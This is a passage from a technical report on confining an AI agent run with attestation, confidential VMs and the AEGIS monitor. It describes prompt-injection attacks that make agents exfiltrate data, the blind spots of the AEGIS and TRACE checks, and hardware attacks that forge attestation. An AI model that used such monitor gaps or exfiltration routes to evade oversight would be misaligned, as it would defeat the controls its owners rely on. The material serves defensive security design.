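| The proxy reloads its policy | Shows it if IMA measures the new file | Shows it only if software in the VM measures the new policy |
| Someone loads a kernel module | Shows it if the IMA policy covers modules | Same condition for the guest kernel, and no coverage of the host's |
| An attacker exploits the proxy or the kernel in memory | Usually looks the same | Usually looks the same |
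| Someone restores the run's VM from a snapshot | Looks the same, because it covers the host | Can look the same if the host restores only an older disk |
| The run's VM moves to another host | Looks the same, but run R is no longer there | Has a different chip's signature |

A policy reload can be legitimate, such as when a person approves a third host halfway through run R. The owner then has to register the new list's hash before the proxy loads it, or a healthy run will fail the next check. IMA can miss a reload because it normally records an unchanged file only once per boot. If the proxy goes back to a looser list that it used for another run that morning, the log may gain no entry. The supervisor can avoid this by extending a TPM register with the list's hash and the run's identifier at every reload. Since nobody can undo an extension, even a list that was in force for only ten seconds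 would appear at the next check.

A kernel module is code that Linux adds to the running kernel, and it has all the kernel's powers. IMA can hash a module before it runs, so a malicious module cannot remove its own hash from the register. But it can interfere with everything IMA records afterwards, so a verifier that finds an unapproved module should treat the whole node as compromised.

An exploit in memory is harder to detect. An attacker can take over the running proxy without changing its file, so every later quote can pass, however often the verifier requests one. IMA may detect a new program that the attacker starts, but not if the attacker already controls the kernel. Rebooting node B between runs would clear the memory and expose any measured file that the attacker had changed on disk. According to Keylime's documentation, a separate management controller on a physical server also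 gives strong assurance that only authenticated firmware loads.

A snapshot is a saved copy of a VM's memory and disk. Restoring one can bring back a permission that the owner has since withdrawn, or reset a timer so that it has more time left. If node B were itself a rented VM, restoring it might also return its virtual TPM to an earlier state. The log and registers would then match, but both would omit the latest changes. The time limit and the token's expiry should therefore be kept where restoring a snapshot can't change them. For run R, the credential service already enforces the token's expiry from another machine.

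After run R migrates away from node B, B can keep producing valid quotes even though it no longer hosts the run. The verifier can also ask for a signature with the run's private key, which helps as long as nobody copied that key to the new host. Forbidding migration is simpler and has little downside for a 30-minute run.

### The exposure window

Even a detectable change goes unanswered until the next check. Let *T* be the interval between checks, *v* the time to verify a quote and *s* the time to stop the run. If the change is equally likely at any moment, then

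longest exposure = *T* + *v* + *s*

average exposure = *T*/2 + *v* + *s*

If checks run every 60 seconds, and it takes 2 seconds to verify each one and 5 to stop the run, the longest exposure is 67 seconds and the average is 37. At 100 Mbit/s (12.5 MB a second), the agent could send out up to about 840 MB in 67 seconds, more than enough for most source-code repositories. An intruder who can see the checks can act just after one, so the owner should plan for the longest exposure.

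The table varies the interval and keeps the same verifying and stopping times. The last column uses the 725 milliseconds that Schear and colleagues measured for a physical TPM to create a quote.

| Interval | Longest exposure | Average exposure | Most data sent | Share of time the TPM spends on quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 307 s | 157 s | 3.8 GB | 0.2% |
| 60 s | 67 s | 37 s | 840 MB | 1.2% |
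| 10 s | 17 s | 12 s | 210 MB | 7% |
| 1 s | 8 s | 7.5 s | 100 MB | 73% |

Shortening the interval between quotes from 60 seconds to 10 removes 50 seconds of exposure. Shortening it further to 1 second removes only 9 more and keeps the TPM busy most of the time, which would delay admission quotes for other runs. The verifier's capacity also limits how often it can check each node. If the slowest rate that Schear and colleagues measured, 208 quotes a second, held for a larger fleet, one verifier could check about 12,000 nodes every minute but only about 2,000 every ten seconds.

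Shortening the interval between checks cannot bring the exposure below the 7 seconds needed to verify and stop a run. The owner may gain more by stopping runs faster or by limiting how fast they can send data. Capping run R at 10 Mbit/s would cut the 840 MB to 84 MB without extra checks.

The formula also assumes that node B answers. An intruder could block the answer, so the verifier has to treat silence as a failure after some wait, and that wait adds to the exposure. With a 10-second wait, the longest exposure in the 60-second case could reach 77 seconds.

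An agent's actions, rather than a timer, can also trigger checks. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a system that checks requests from other organisations' agents before acting on them, by comparing the calling agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions. In simulation, every attempt to swap in another model succeeded without this comparison and failed with it. All of ATI's checks together added only about 174 microseconds per request, because they compared values inside one process, without signed evidence or any measurement of the host. The comparison also ran only once, when a request entered the system, so agents that the request reached later went unchecked.

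For run R, the credential service could ask for a fresh quote whenever the supervisor uses the repository token. This would add a second or more to each request, but the run could no longer keep fetching from the repository for a minute after a detectable change on node B.

### Responding to a failed check

| Response | What it stops | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw credentials | New requests to the services that accept them | The agent's work in progress, its memory and its files |
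| Cut the network | Outgoing data and incoming instructions | Memory and files, though open connections break |
| Pause the VM | Everything the agent is doing | Memory and files as they were at that moment |
| Destroy the VM | The run, permanently | Only what someone has already copied elsewhere |

If the check failed because node B's host may be compromised, the owner cannot rely on B to pause or destroy anything, because an intruder could report success and let the agent continue. The credential service can withdraw the token without B's help, and the cluster's firewall can cut B off. Cutting B off also interrupts its other runs, which is justified when the host is suspect but excessive when only run R's policy was wrong.

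A sensible order for run R is to withdraw the token and cut the network, pause the microVM, copy what an investigator will need, and then destroy the microVM. Copying a few gigabytes of memory takes time, but by then the agent can't send anything out. This order also limits the damage from a false alarm. If a kernel update makes forty healthy nodes fail attestation at once, the organisation can restore their tokens and connections, but it can't recover any runs it has already destroyed.

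The evidence to keep includes the failed quote with its logs, the last quote that passed, and the reference values in force at the time. Together they show roughly when the change happened and what the verifier compared. An installation may not keep them by default. In 2023, Red Hat described Keylime as a system of instant verdicts, each invalidating the last. Red Hat's proposal for durable attestation adds a permanent record that someone can replay later, for example to prove to a third party that a machine was in a known state at a particular time.

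A copy of the node's memory may contain the repository's contents, and keeping one conflicts with run R's requirement to leave nothing behind. The owner should include a rule for this in the boundary, for instance one that allows a copy after a failed check if it goes to the owner's storage and none of it stays on the node.

### AEGIS

An agent can do harm without changing the platform. Li and colleagues designed AEGIS for research clusters, where an agent might read a data file containing an attacker's hidden instructions. The agent would then gather data with its user's permissions and send it out inside ordinary encrypted requests to its model provider. The user's credentials would be valid and every platform measurement would still match, so AEGIS checks the agent's actions instead.

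Each agent has a profile that limits its files, network destinations, tools, resources and exchanges with other agents. The user can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model draft it from the task description. The verifier checks each one-second bundle from the node's collector against this profile, and issues random challenges so that a node cannot delay its reports. It also compares agents and raises an alert if one writes a file that another reads soon afterwards, since the first may be passing data to the second.

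Depending on how serious the violation is, AEGIS slows the job down, removes its access to shared files, suspends it through the Slurm scheduler, or terminates it and revokes its credentials.

Slowing down the job would be a poor first response for run R, because a password is only a few dozen bytes and an agent with little processor time could still send one.

Li and colleagues tested four attacks on a real cluster node, three times each:

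| Attack | How it reaches the agent | Median data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned file | Instructions in a shared data file | 68 bytes |
| Shared node | Instructions that another job left in a temporary directory | 50 bytes |
| Compromised tool | Instructions in a tool's output | 519 bytes |
| Coordinated theft | One agent leaves data for another to send | 503 bytes |

AEGIS detected all twelve attempts in the first bundle after each attack began. The median delay was about 500 milliseconds because the researchers started each attack halfway through a one-second interval. The byte counts are low because the attacks carried little data. At 100 Mbit/s, an agent could send about 6 MB in the same half second. The delays don't include the time to stop the job.

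These tests offer a rare measurement of what shorter intervals cost:

| Interval | Detection delay | Verifier's processor use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 50 ms | 0.439% |
| 1 s | 500 ms | 0.039% |
| 10 s | 5 s | 0.0039% |

The collector adds more overhead than the verifier. It slowed a program that only opened files by 24% and one that only read them by 28%. In simulated mixed workloads, total overhead was 1.1% with 10 agents and 4.0% with 500.

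Li and colleagues also replayed the attacks in a controlled test against other defences. A data-leak filter, file auditing and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four, and analysing each agent separately caught none. When they removed any one of AEGIS's four specialised checks, it missed exactly one attack, and with only file-path rules it missed all four. One of the specialised checks matches known malicious instructions and is off by default, so the default settings would have caught three. This close fit between checks and attacks suggests that AEGIS's full detection depended on which attacks the researchers chose. An attacker who knew the profile might well do better.

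AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows totaling 42 actions. That is too few actions to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 7% per action, even if they were a random sample of real work. AEGIS can also miss harmful behavior, because an agent breaks no rule if it reads only permitted files and sends them to a permitted host within its data allowance.

AEGIS requires a site that controls how jobs start and stop. It responds through the scheduler, and Li and colleagues assume that the scheduler, the kernel and the collector are trustworthy. The organisation that owns run R could meet these conditions on node A. On node B, a collector would have to run in the guest kernel to see the agent's file access, and an agent that took over that kernel could stop it from reporting. On node C, the outside company controls the host and could ignore an order to stop the run.

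### Run records and TRACE

After run R ends, someone outside the organisation may want to know which policy applied and what the agent did. The TRACE specification defines a signed record for this purpose. The example in AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1*, the package page of the project that publishes it, has these main fields:

| Field | What it records | Standard it builds on |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | The agent's identity | SPIFFE |
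| `model` | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights | SPDX or CycloneDX, formats for listing components |
| `runtime` | Hardware platform and measurement | RATS and EAT |
| `policy` | The policy's hash, version and enforcement mode | None listed |
| `data_class` | A label such as "confidential" | None listed |
| `tool_transcript` | A hash of the tool calls, and their number | MCP and A2A, protocols for calling tools and other agents |
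| `build_provenance` | Who built the software and a hash of it | SLSA, a framework for describing builds |
| `appraisal` | The verifier's verdict | EAT Attestation Results |
| `transparency` | A link to an entry in an append-only ledger | SCITT, an IETF design for such ledgers |
| `cnf` | A public key for checking the signature | None listed |

The whole record is a single EAT. Version 0.1 is a draft and may change before version 1.0. It is also unclear who hosts the technical work. The Linux Foundation named the Coalition for Secure AI in its August announcement, but Infosecurity Magazine later reported that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed the coalition from their statements.

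A valid signature proves that whoever holds the private key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. To connect the key to a particular program, the relying party also needs hardware evidence. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* describes the reference implementation, a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy. The gateway can run in protected hardware and measures its code, policy and settings before it handles any call. It also has a software mode, in which it signs records without hardware evidence. According to the package page *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, automatic selection in version 0.2.0 fell back to software if the gateway found no suitable hardware. According to the newer documentation, the gateway refuses to start in that case unless the user has chosen the development mode.

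Even with hardware evidence, the record contains whatever the measured software put there. A gateway that reaches a model through a provider's interface cannot hash the model's weights, so it has to copy the hash from somewhere. The data label depends on someone's judgement. In the example, the verdict in `appraisal` is just text with a link to the verifier, so a cautious relying party would get the signed result from the verifier itself.

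The gateway's enforcement mode determines what happens to calls that the policy forbids. The default mode blocks them, advisory mode logs them but lets them through, and silent mode lets them through without logging them. A record that names the right policy therefore doesn't establish that the gateway blocked forbidden calls.

The list of tool calls can also be incomplete. Each entry in the gateway's log includes a hash of the one before, so deleting an entry breaks the chain, but a call that never passed through the gateway leaves no gap. In *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, Siddique (2026), an executive at OPAQUE, explains that the record covers which tools the agent called through the gateway, the policy decision on each call and which policy was loaded. It does not yet cover what happens on the tool's own server, and it does not prove that the policy was the right one. If a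 script in run R opened its own connection, the call would be missing from the record unless another control forced the traffic through the gateway.

Other proposed formats have to deal with omissions too. An IETF draft on records of agents' actions argues that logs under the operator's control are not enough, because the operator can change them, and calls for records that make omissions detectable. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a broader format that includes messages, reasoning traces and system events. The additional types of entry give an investigator more to compare, but the software that writes them can still leave something out.

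The timing of TRACE records is also a weakness for run R. By default, the gateway produces one record per session, so the owner would receive it after the agent had finished, but it can produce one per call instead. The gateway's attestation remains valid for 24 hours by default, 48 times as long as run R, although a policy reload triggers a new one. The owner could shorten that period, but an attacker who had exploited the gateway in memory could still sign false records with its genuine key. Siddique reports that the project has checked its AMD and Intel verifiers against genuine hardware evidence but has not yet done the same for TPMs, node B's only source of evidence.

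## When the node's operator is not trusted

Software for confining agents usually assumes that the machine's operator can be trusted. NVIDIA states this assumption for NemoClaw, its software for running agents such as OpenClaw in OpenShell sandboxes. NemoClaw can lock an agent's configuration so that the agent cannot change it. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Base for Lifecycle and Shields Control* lists the operator, the NemoClaw program on the host, OpenShell's control plane, the container runtime and the fixed contents of the image as trusted, and the agent and everything it can write to as untrusted. It excludes attackers with root (the administrator account) on the host from its scope, because whoever has root "already controls the sandbox runtime".

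That suits nodes A and B, where the organisation that owns run R also administers the hosts. On node C, it would assume that the operator is trustworthy, which the organisation can't take for granted. Before NemoClaw reports a configuration as locked, its host program checks file permissions, owners and content hashes, but node C's operator could replace that program with one that always reports success. Isolating the host more strongly from the agent doesn't help much against a malicious operator. NOFire, which runs each of its agents' tasks in a separate microVM, still lists a malicious host as "open for everyone, including us" in *The Sandboxing Manifesto*, published by thereliabilityengineering.

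### Four powers of an operator

How far the evidence can be trusted depends on what the operator can do to the machine. The table lists the operator's possible powers, starting with the weakest. Its entries apply to a physical TPM with an IMA policy like node B's, and to a confidential VM like node C's, running an image the owner built.

| Operator's power | What TPM evidence still establishes | What confidential-VM evidence still establishes |
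|---|---|---|
| Editing configuration | What the host booted and which measured files it loaded, including an edited file if the IMA policy covers it | Which image and policy the VM started with, but nothing about settings on the host |
| Root on the host | What the host booted. Later entries are reliable only while the running kernel is intact | Which image and policy the VM started with, and that the host's ordinary software cannot read its memory |
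| Control of the hypervisor | Which hypervisor file the host loaded, but not what the hypervisor does with a run's memory. Nothing, if this hypervisor also provides the TPM | As for root, unless the processor or its firmware has an exploitable flaw |
| Physical access | Little, because attackers with physical access have fed a TPM invented measurements | Little against an operator who attacks the memory hardware |

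These powers don't always belong to the same person. A data-centre technician may be able to open the machine but have no password for it, while a remote administrator has the password but no physical access. This matters because some of the physical attacks below also require control of the host's software. Node C's operator may have all four powers, so the owner of run R should plan for the last row unless someone else demonstrably controls the building.

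### Physical attacks on memory

Confidential VMs encrypt their memory, but on current server processors the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form. The original PC version of Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions), which protects part of a program instead of a whole VM, varied the encryption at every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the server design gave up such guarantees to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

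Four attacks have since exploited this weaker encryption. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) altered memory modules to misreport their size. The processor then sees "ghost" regions that overlap with protected memory (*When Memory Lies*, a talk on the attack). The other three use an interposer, a small board between a memory module and its slot. Battering RAM redirects memory accesses while the machine is running, whereas WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the encrypted traffic and use repeated values to recover secrets.

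The accounts of Battering RAM below come from SecurityWeek and KU Leuven, where some of the attack's researchers work. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the WireTap researchers. Intel replied in a notice on the first two interposer attacks and in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

| Attack | Equipment cost | Hardware affected | What the researchers obtained | Vendor's reply |
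|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Low | DDR4 and DDR5 memory, mainly with AMD's EPYC processors | The ability to corrupt and replay the encrypted memory of SEV-SNP VMs | AMD fixed it in firmware |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 memory, with SGX and SEV-SNP | Readable contents of SGX memory, and a break of SEV's attestation on fully patched systems | Intel: out of scope |
| WireTap | Higher than for Battering RAM | DDR4 memory, with 3rd-generation Intel Xeon | SGX attestation keys | Intel: out of scope |
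| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 memory, with 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 and AMD's Zen 5 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential VM | Both: out of scope. AMD plans no fix |

BadRAM is the exception because a firmware check can detect an altered memory module. According to Kaspersky, AMD added such a check for its 3rd- and 4th-generation EPYC processors, and Intel's TDX seems to have had one already. According to heise online's *BadRAM*, the weakness affects both AMD and Intel in principle but gives attackers more options on EPYC. A check at boot doesn't detect Battering RAM, because its interposer behaves normally until someone switches it on.

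In their work on TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues report extracting an attestation key only on Intel. On AMD's Zen 5, they recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran in a confidential VM. That is a serious breach of the VM's secrecy, and a stolen TLS key would also allow the relay attacks on attested connections, but it does not by itself let an attacker forge AMD quotes. Secondary accounts sometimes overstate the AMD result, such as a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk that describes the attack as extracting attestation keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP.

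Earlier research had estimated that an interposer setup cost about $170,000, which made such attacks look feasible only for governments. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Physical access, rather than cost, is now the main obstacle, and a short visit may be enough. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers see a plausible threat from rogue cloud employees, technicians, law enforcement and anyone who handles memory modules during manufacture or shipping. With BadRAM, an attacker who has altered a memory module can do the rest remotely, and according to Kaspersky, some modules may even allow the alteration to be made remotely.

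TEE.fail also requires a compromised operating-system kernel, as Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. A technician alone couldn't carry it out, but it would be possible for the operator of node C, who has both the machine and its root password.

Intel and AMD call these attacks out of scope, and neither had promised complete protection from someone with physical access. They designed the technology for data centres whose operators keep intruders out. But customers often buy it to avoid trusting the operator, and run R's owner would be using it that way on node C. A fix is also unlikely soon. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that a microcode update cannot change how current processors encrypt memory.

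### One extracted key against one breached machine

An operator who breaches one machine can spy only on the runs that the scheduler sends to it, but anyone who holds an attestation key can sign quotes on any computer, including one with no confidential VM.

A forger with the extracted Intel key can make node C's quote pass all seven of the verifier's checks. The key came from a machine with Intel's "UpToDate" status, so the signature, revocation and firmware checks pass. The forger writes the rest of the quote, and can make it show debugging as off, contain the verifier's fresh nonce and the forger's own public key, and list exactly the measurements and configuration digest that the owner approved. Binding the quote to the connection doesn't help, because the connection does end at the computer that signed the quote.

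Every "attested" entry in run R's claims for node C would then be false. The computer could let the agent reach any host and could copy everything the agent reads. A breached machine might host twenty runs at a time, but someone with a key could offer the scheduler 500 such nodes.

Chuang and colleagues tried this on real products. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure, uses TDX to keep its operators from profiting by seeing transactions early, but the researchers showed that an operator could still do so undetected. They also passed the checks in Phala's dstack software while running a notebook server and a chat interface for a language model without any protection. In these tests they presented another computer's NVIDIA evidence as their own. This works because a forged quote falsely shows that the software linking the processor to its GPU is running.

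*TEE Anchor* explains that a quote forged with a stolen key can still be traced to the chip the key came from, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that chip. This doesn't help a verifier that accepts any genuine Intel chip, but one with a list of approved chips will reject the forgeries unless the breached chip is on the list. That verifier could also raise an alarm when 500 supposedly separate machines all present the same chip identifier.

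### Side channels and other software attacks

An operator may not need to open the machine to recover a confidential VM's secrets. The hypervisor on node C cannot read the VM's memory, but it still shares a processor with the VM and decides when the VM runs. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) surveys attacks that recover secrets by watching how encrypted memory changes, reading the processor's performance counters, or monitoring its power use. A hypervisor can also make these observations more precise by interrupting the VM so often that the VM advances almost one instruction at a time.

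AMD has responded in recent processors by hiding encrypted memory from the hypervisor and isolating the performance counters. Unmitigated Risk's timeline lists two attacks on TDX in 2024, TDXdown and Heckler, and another attack that year, HyperTheft, that extracted the weights of AI models. For an agent run, the likely targets are keys and model weights, because an attacker can recognise when a program uses them. It is harder to judge how much of an ordinary source-code repository an attacker could recover this way. The quote would not change during the attack.

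Other attacks change what the VM does. Shen and Qin cite work by Takekoshi and colleagues on the hardware description tables that a host passes to a guest when the guest starts. The launch measurement omits these tables, but they can contain code that the guest's kernel runs. So a verifier could recognise the right image while the operator's code was running inside the VM. The owner of run R should find out whether the measurement omits anything else the host supplies to the VM.

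The parts that enforce the protection have also had flaws. In October 2025, AMD disclosed that a host administrator could alter the table that records which VM owns which page of memory, according to Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*. The flaw affected three generations of EPYC processors. Another flaw in how processors checked the signatures on their own microcode let an administrator load malicious microcode.

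### Firmware rollback on EPYC Milan

Fixing flaws in firmware only helps if the operator cannot quietly go back to the old version. In AMD's first versions of SEV, the signing key stayed the same across updates, so an attacker could install vulnerable firmware, extract the key and sign reports that named the new version. SEV-SNP gives each version its own key instead. The chip starts from a secret seed and hashes it repeatedly, with more hashes for older versions. In simplified form, if *s(v)* is the secret for version *v* and *H* is the hash function, then

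*s(v − 1) = H(s(v))*

Firmware at version 5 can compute the secrets for versions 4 and below, but it would have to reverse the hash to obtain the secret for version 6. The scheme works as long as no firmware can read the seed.

Shen and Qin extracted that seed from EPYC 7003 (Milan) processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP, using only software. An earlier attack had required tampering with the processor's power supply. Anyone who has the seed can compute the key for any version and sign a report for firmware the chip is not running.

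The attack has two stages. The first runs unauthorised code on the security processor, and the second extracts the seed. According to AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, the first stage exploits known flaws that AMD mitigated in 2021 and is "not possible on modern firmware". AMD told the researchers that the second stage required no action because it depends on the first.

This answer seems inadequate for a node like C. The operator chooses the firmware, and the researchers' threat model lets a host administrator reinstall a version from before 2021. Attestation would normally reveal the downgrade, but the operator can use the extracted seed to forge that part of the report. The seed also remains useful after the operator returns to current firmware. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so an owner could reasonably refuse that generation and still accept later ones.

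The episode also shows how much depends on the manufacturer. Intel or AMD decides which attacks to fix and when to revoke a key, and the owner of run R cannot inspect the chip to check either decision. *TEE Anchor* adds that the manufacturer knows the attestation key or the secret behind it. The manufacturer, or someone who stole the key or secret or compelled the manufacturer to help, could therefore sign a quote for a machine that protects nothing. There is no public sign that this has happened, but a quote could not rule it out.

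### What no quote can prevent

Even with perfect hardware, node C's operator can refuse to do the work. The operator allocates the VM's memory and processor time, so it can pause run R, slow it down, disconnect it or delete it. Abdollahi and colleagues accept the same limit in Airlock. The owner can detect a run that stops responding and restart it elsewhere. If an interrupted run would do damage, for example by leaving a database half updated, the owner should divide the work into steps that are safe to repeat.

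A quote also doesn't control what happens to a run's output after it leaves the VM. If run R sends its results to storage that the operator can read, the operator can pass them on without breaking any protection. Encrypting the results for the owner prevents this, although the operator can still see how much data the VM sends, when, and to which address. A service that legitimately receives readable results can also copy them. The owner is therefore trusting every permitted host with whatever the agent has read.

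### Firmware updates and revocation

For flaws that firmware can fix, the verifier has to check that the operator installed the update. AMD makes this possible for some flaws. It says the attestation report shows a guest whether the platform has the microcode fix. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that AMD considers outside its threat model but fixed anyway, with updates in November and December 2025. A bit in the attestation report's platform information shows whether this fix is installed. AMD notes that its package for Milan left the bootloader's version number unchanged, so a verifier that compared only that number might not detect whether the node had the update.

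A firmware update can also make a stolen key obsolete. *TEE Anchor* notes that attestation keys change with every update to the trusted firmware, so a verifier that requires the newest version will reject signatures from older keys. This doesn't help against someone who has Milan's seed, or against an operator who still has the machine and an interposer and can extract the new key too.

Revocation depends on someone discovering the theft. An honest company whose machine was broken into might report it, but an operator who extracted the key from its own machine has no reason to. Even after a report, the manufacturer may take time to act. An organisation that keeps its own list of approved chips can remove the compromised chip immediately.

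### Evidence of which facility holds the machine

Since the physical attacks require access to the machine, several projects try to prove who has that access. They mostly rely on an identifier that is unique to each processor. *TEE Anchor* compares several of them:

| Approach | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, through a signing key that it issues for a particular cloud provider | SEV-SNP, at registered cloud providers |
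| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner, who signs its identifier | SGX and TDX |
| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation, which signs the chip's identifier | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm CCA |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, which certifies a TPM linked to the confidential VM | Machines with a physical or virtual TPM |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations, by majority vote | Machines in the group's shared register |

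*TEE Anchor*'s method adds about 5 milliseconds to a verification. The organisation that manages the chips issues a certificate for each one, and the verifier compares the identifier in that certificate with the one in the quote. Data Center Execution Assurance, described in *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025), takes longer because it waits for a TPM quote, which takes about 300 milliseconds with a virtual TPM and 550 with a physical one. The Proof of Cloud Alliance requires more work before it registers a machine. Depending on the case, a member visits in person or the machine gets a tamper-evident radio tag.

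Who signs the evidence matters more than which format they use. If the company that runs node C owns the building and certifies its own chips, the owner of run R learns from the certificate that node C is held by the company they distrust. *TEE Anchor* excludes attackers with access to the organisation's machines from its threat model and acknowledges that its guarantee rests on the organisation's physical security. The evidence is stronger if node C's operator rents the machine from a large cloud provider, because the operator can then have root without being able to insert an interposer, and the provider can vouch for the hardware.

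*V-PEA* (Krishnan, 2026), a proposal to the IETF, tries to establish a machine's location directly by combining it with the machine's state in a single TPM quote. The location can come from a satellite receiver or a mobile network. The machine hashes the location together with the TPM's public key, the sensor's identifier, a nonce, the time and the hash of a program on the node, and the TPM signs the result. Moving the location to another machine's quote would therefore invalidate the signature. The machine can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it is within an approved area without revealing its coordinates.

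The TPM signs whatever location it receives, however, and the draft assumes that someone has established the sensor's integrity by other means, such as an inventory. An operator who feeds the satellite receiver a false signal would get a genuine quote containing a false location. A statement from the mobile network offers a second source, but the network signs only the location data, not the TPM's key or the nonce, so its signature alone doesn't show which machine was there or when. An approved area may also be a whole country. Proof that a machine is in that country can satisfy a law on where data must stay, but it doesn't show who can open the rack.

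### Physical controls and audits

Chuang and colleagues suggest letting users approve individual processors they know are in secure places. Somebody has to keep those places secure, with locked racks, cameras, seals on the machines and records of who opened them. Because TEE.fail requires both a modified kernel and physical access, splitting those two powers between different people, preferably at different companies, also helps.

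An audit can check such controls only on the day of the visit. If audits are yearly, an operator has the other 364 days to open a machine, and Schneier says TEE.fail takes three minutes. Continuous records and seals are therefore more useful than the visit, which mainly confirms that they exist and that someone reviews them.

The controls also have to start before the machine reaches the building, because somebody can alter a memory module in transit. *TEE Anchor* leaves the organisation to deal with supply-chain tampering, and suggests resetting a machine's platform secrets when it enters service. A reset would make any keys stolen earlier useless, but it wouldn't remove an altered module.

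### Financial penalties

Another approach is to make cheating expensive. On Tangle, a network where independent operators run agents for customers, each operator declares which isolation it offers, from Docker containers to microVMs. According to Tangle's *Sandboxing and Safety*, operators who fail to maintain the isolation they promised can be "slashed", meaning they lose money they have deposited. Each session produces a log of the agent's actions, data on its timing and resource use, and copies of its files, which customers can use in a dispute.

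A deposit deters a purely self-interested operator only if the expected loss exceeds the gain. If *p* is the chance that the customer detects and proves the violation, *S* the deposit and *G* the operator's total gain, the condition is

*p × S > G*

Suppose a copied repository is worth $5,000 to node C's operator and the chance of proving the theft is 10%. A deposit of just over $50,000 would deter one theft. If the operator can copy twenty repositories before anyone notices, the deposit has to exceed $1 million.

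The difficulty is that *p* is low for secret copying. A customer can show that a run stopped early or that an agent escaped from its sandbox, but an operator who reads a VM's memory through an interposer leaves nothing in the session log. A log from the operator's own host is weak evidence against that operator anyway. Penalties therefore work better against refusals of service and careless isolation, which attestation handles badly, than against secret copying. They also compensate the customer but cannot make a copied repository confidential again.

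### Keeping powers off the node

None of these remedies makes node C's operator trustworthy, but the operator can misuse only what reaches the node. The owner of run R can therefore keep credentials, model access and sensitive network routes on servers the owner controls. The VM on node C then has a single key that identifies the run, and sends requests to those servers.

The owner's broker, which already runs on a separate server, would fetch the repository for the run. It would first check the run's key and time limit, and that the request only reads that repository. A model gateway on another of the owner's servers handles and counts requests to the model. The repository server accepts connections only from the broker, so the operator gains nothing by learning its address.

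To see the benefit, suppose node C's quote is forged and the operator controls everything the owner believes is in the VM.

| Power | If it is on the node | If it is behind the owner's service |
|---|---|---|
| Repository access | The operator can copy the credential and use it from anywhere while it lasts | The operator can read one repository for 30 minutes, and the broker records each request |
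| Model access | The operator can spend money with the provider's key | The operator can use the run's remaining allowance |
| Internal network | The operator can try every server that the node can reach | The operator can reach only what the gateway forwards |

Airlock also keeps the credentials out of the agent's VM, but stores them on the same machine. Moving them to the owner's servers also protects them from attacks on that machine.

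The arrangement adds a trip to every request and makes the broker a valuable target, because it holds the credentials for many runs. The broker also cannot recall data it has sent, so if the agent needs the whole repository to compile a project, the operator of a forged node gets all of it. The owner can send less when the task allows it. If run R has to work on one 5 MB directory in a 400 MB repository, the broker could serve only that directory and withhold nearly 99% of the data.

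The results need protection too, because a dishonest operator could add a backdoor to the code the agent writes. Run R cannot write to the repository, so its changes come back to the owner as a proposal. The owner should review and test them on another machine before accepting them.

### Run R on node C

With these services in place, the six dimensions depend on node C's operator to different degrees:

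| Dimension | What the owner's side enforces | What still depends on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | The broker refuses writes to the original repository. The VM's mount policy protects the copy from the agent | Whether the operator reads the copy by attacking the hardware |
| Network | The gateway controls access to the owner's servers and the model | Whether the agent can connect directly to a third host |
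| Kernel interface | The quote shows a separate guest kernel | Whether the quote is genuine |
| Credentials | The real credentials never reach the node | Whether the operator steals the run's key, which works for at most 30 minutes |
| Resources | The gateway limits the number of model requests | The limits of 4 CPUs and 8 GiB |
| Lifetime | The broker and gateway stop serving the run after 30 minutes | Whether the operator stops the VM and deletes its data |

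Resources are the least worrying of these, because the operator pays for the processors and memory and so has its own reasons to cap them. The owner can partly enforce the lifetime limit from outside by cutting off access to its gateway, which leaves the agent without its model and able to do little more. An operator who wanted to continue the run could connect another model, but it could also just read the files the run left behind.

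The network limit is the hardest to enforce when the operator is not trusted. The owner can build a second traffic filter into the VM image, so that the agent can connect to a third host only if it defeats that filter and the operator leaves the node's filter open. This makes an accidental leak much less likely. It does not stop an operator who breaches the VM's memory, since that operator already has the data and can send it from any computer.

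Under the owner's original rule, node C still fails the network, resource and lifetime requirements. If the owner needs node C's capacity, they could relax those three requirements for repositories whose disclosure would do little harm, and keep the other repositories on node B.
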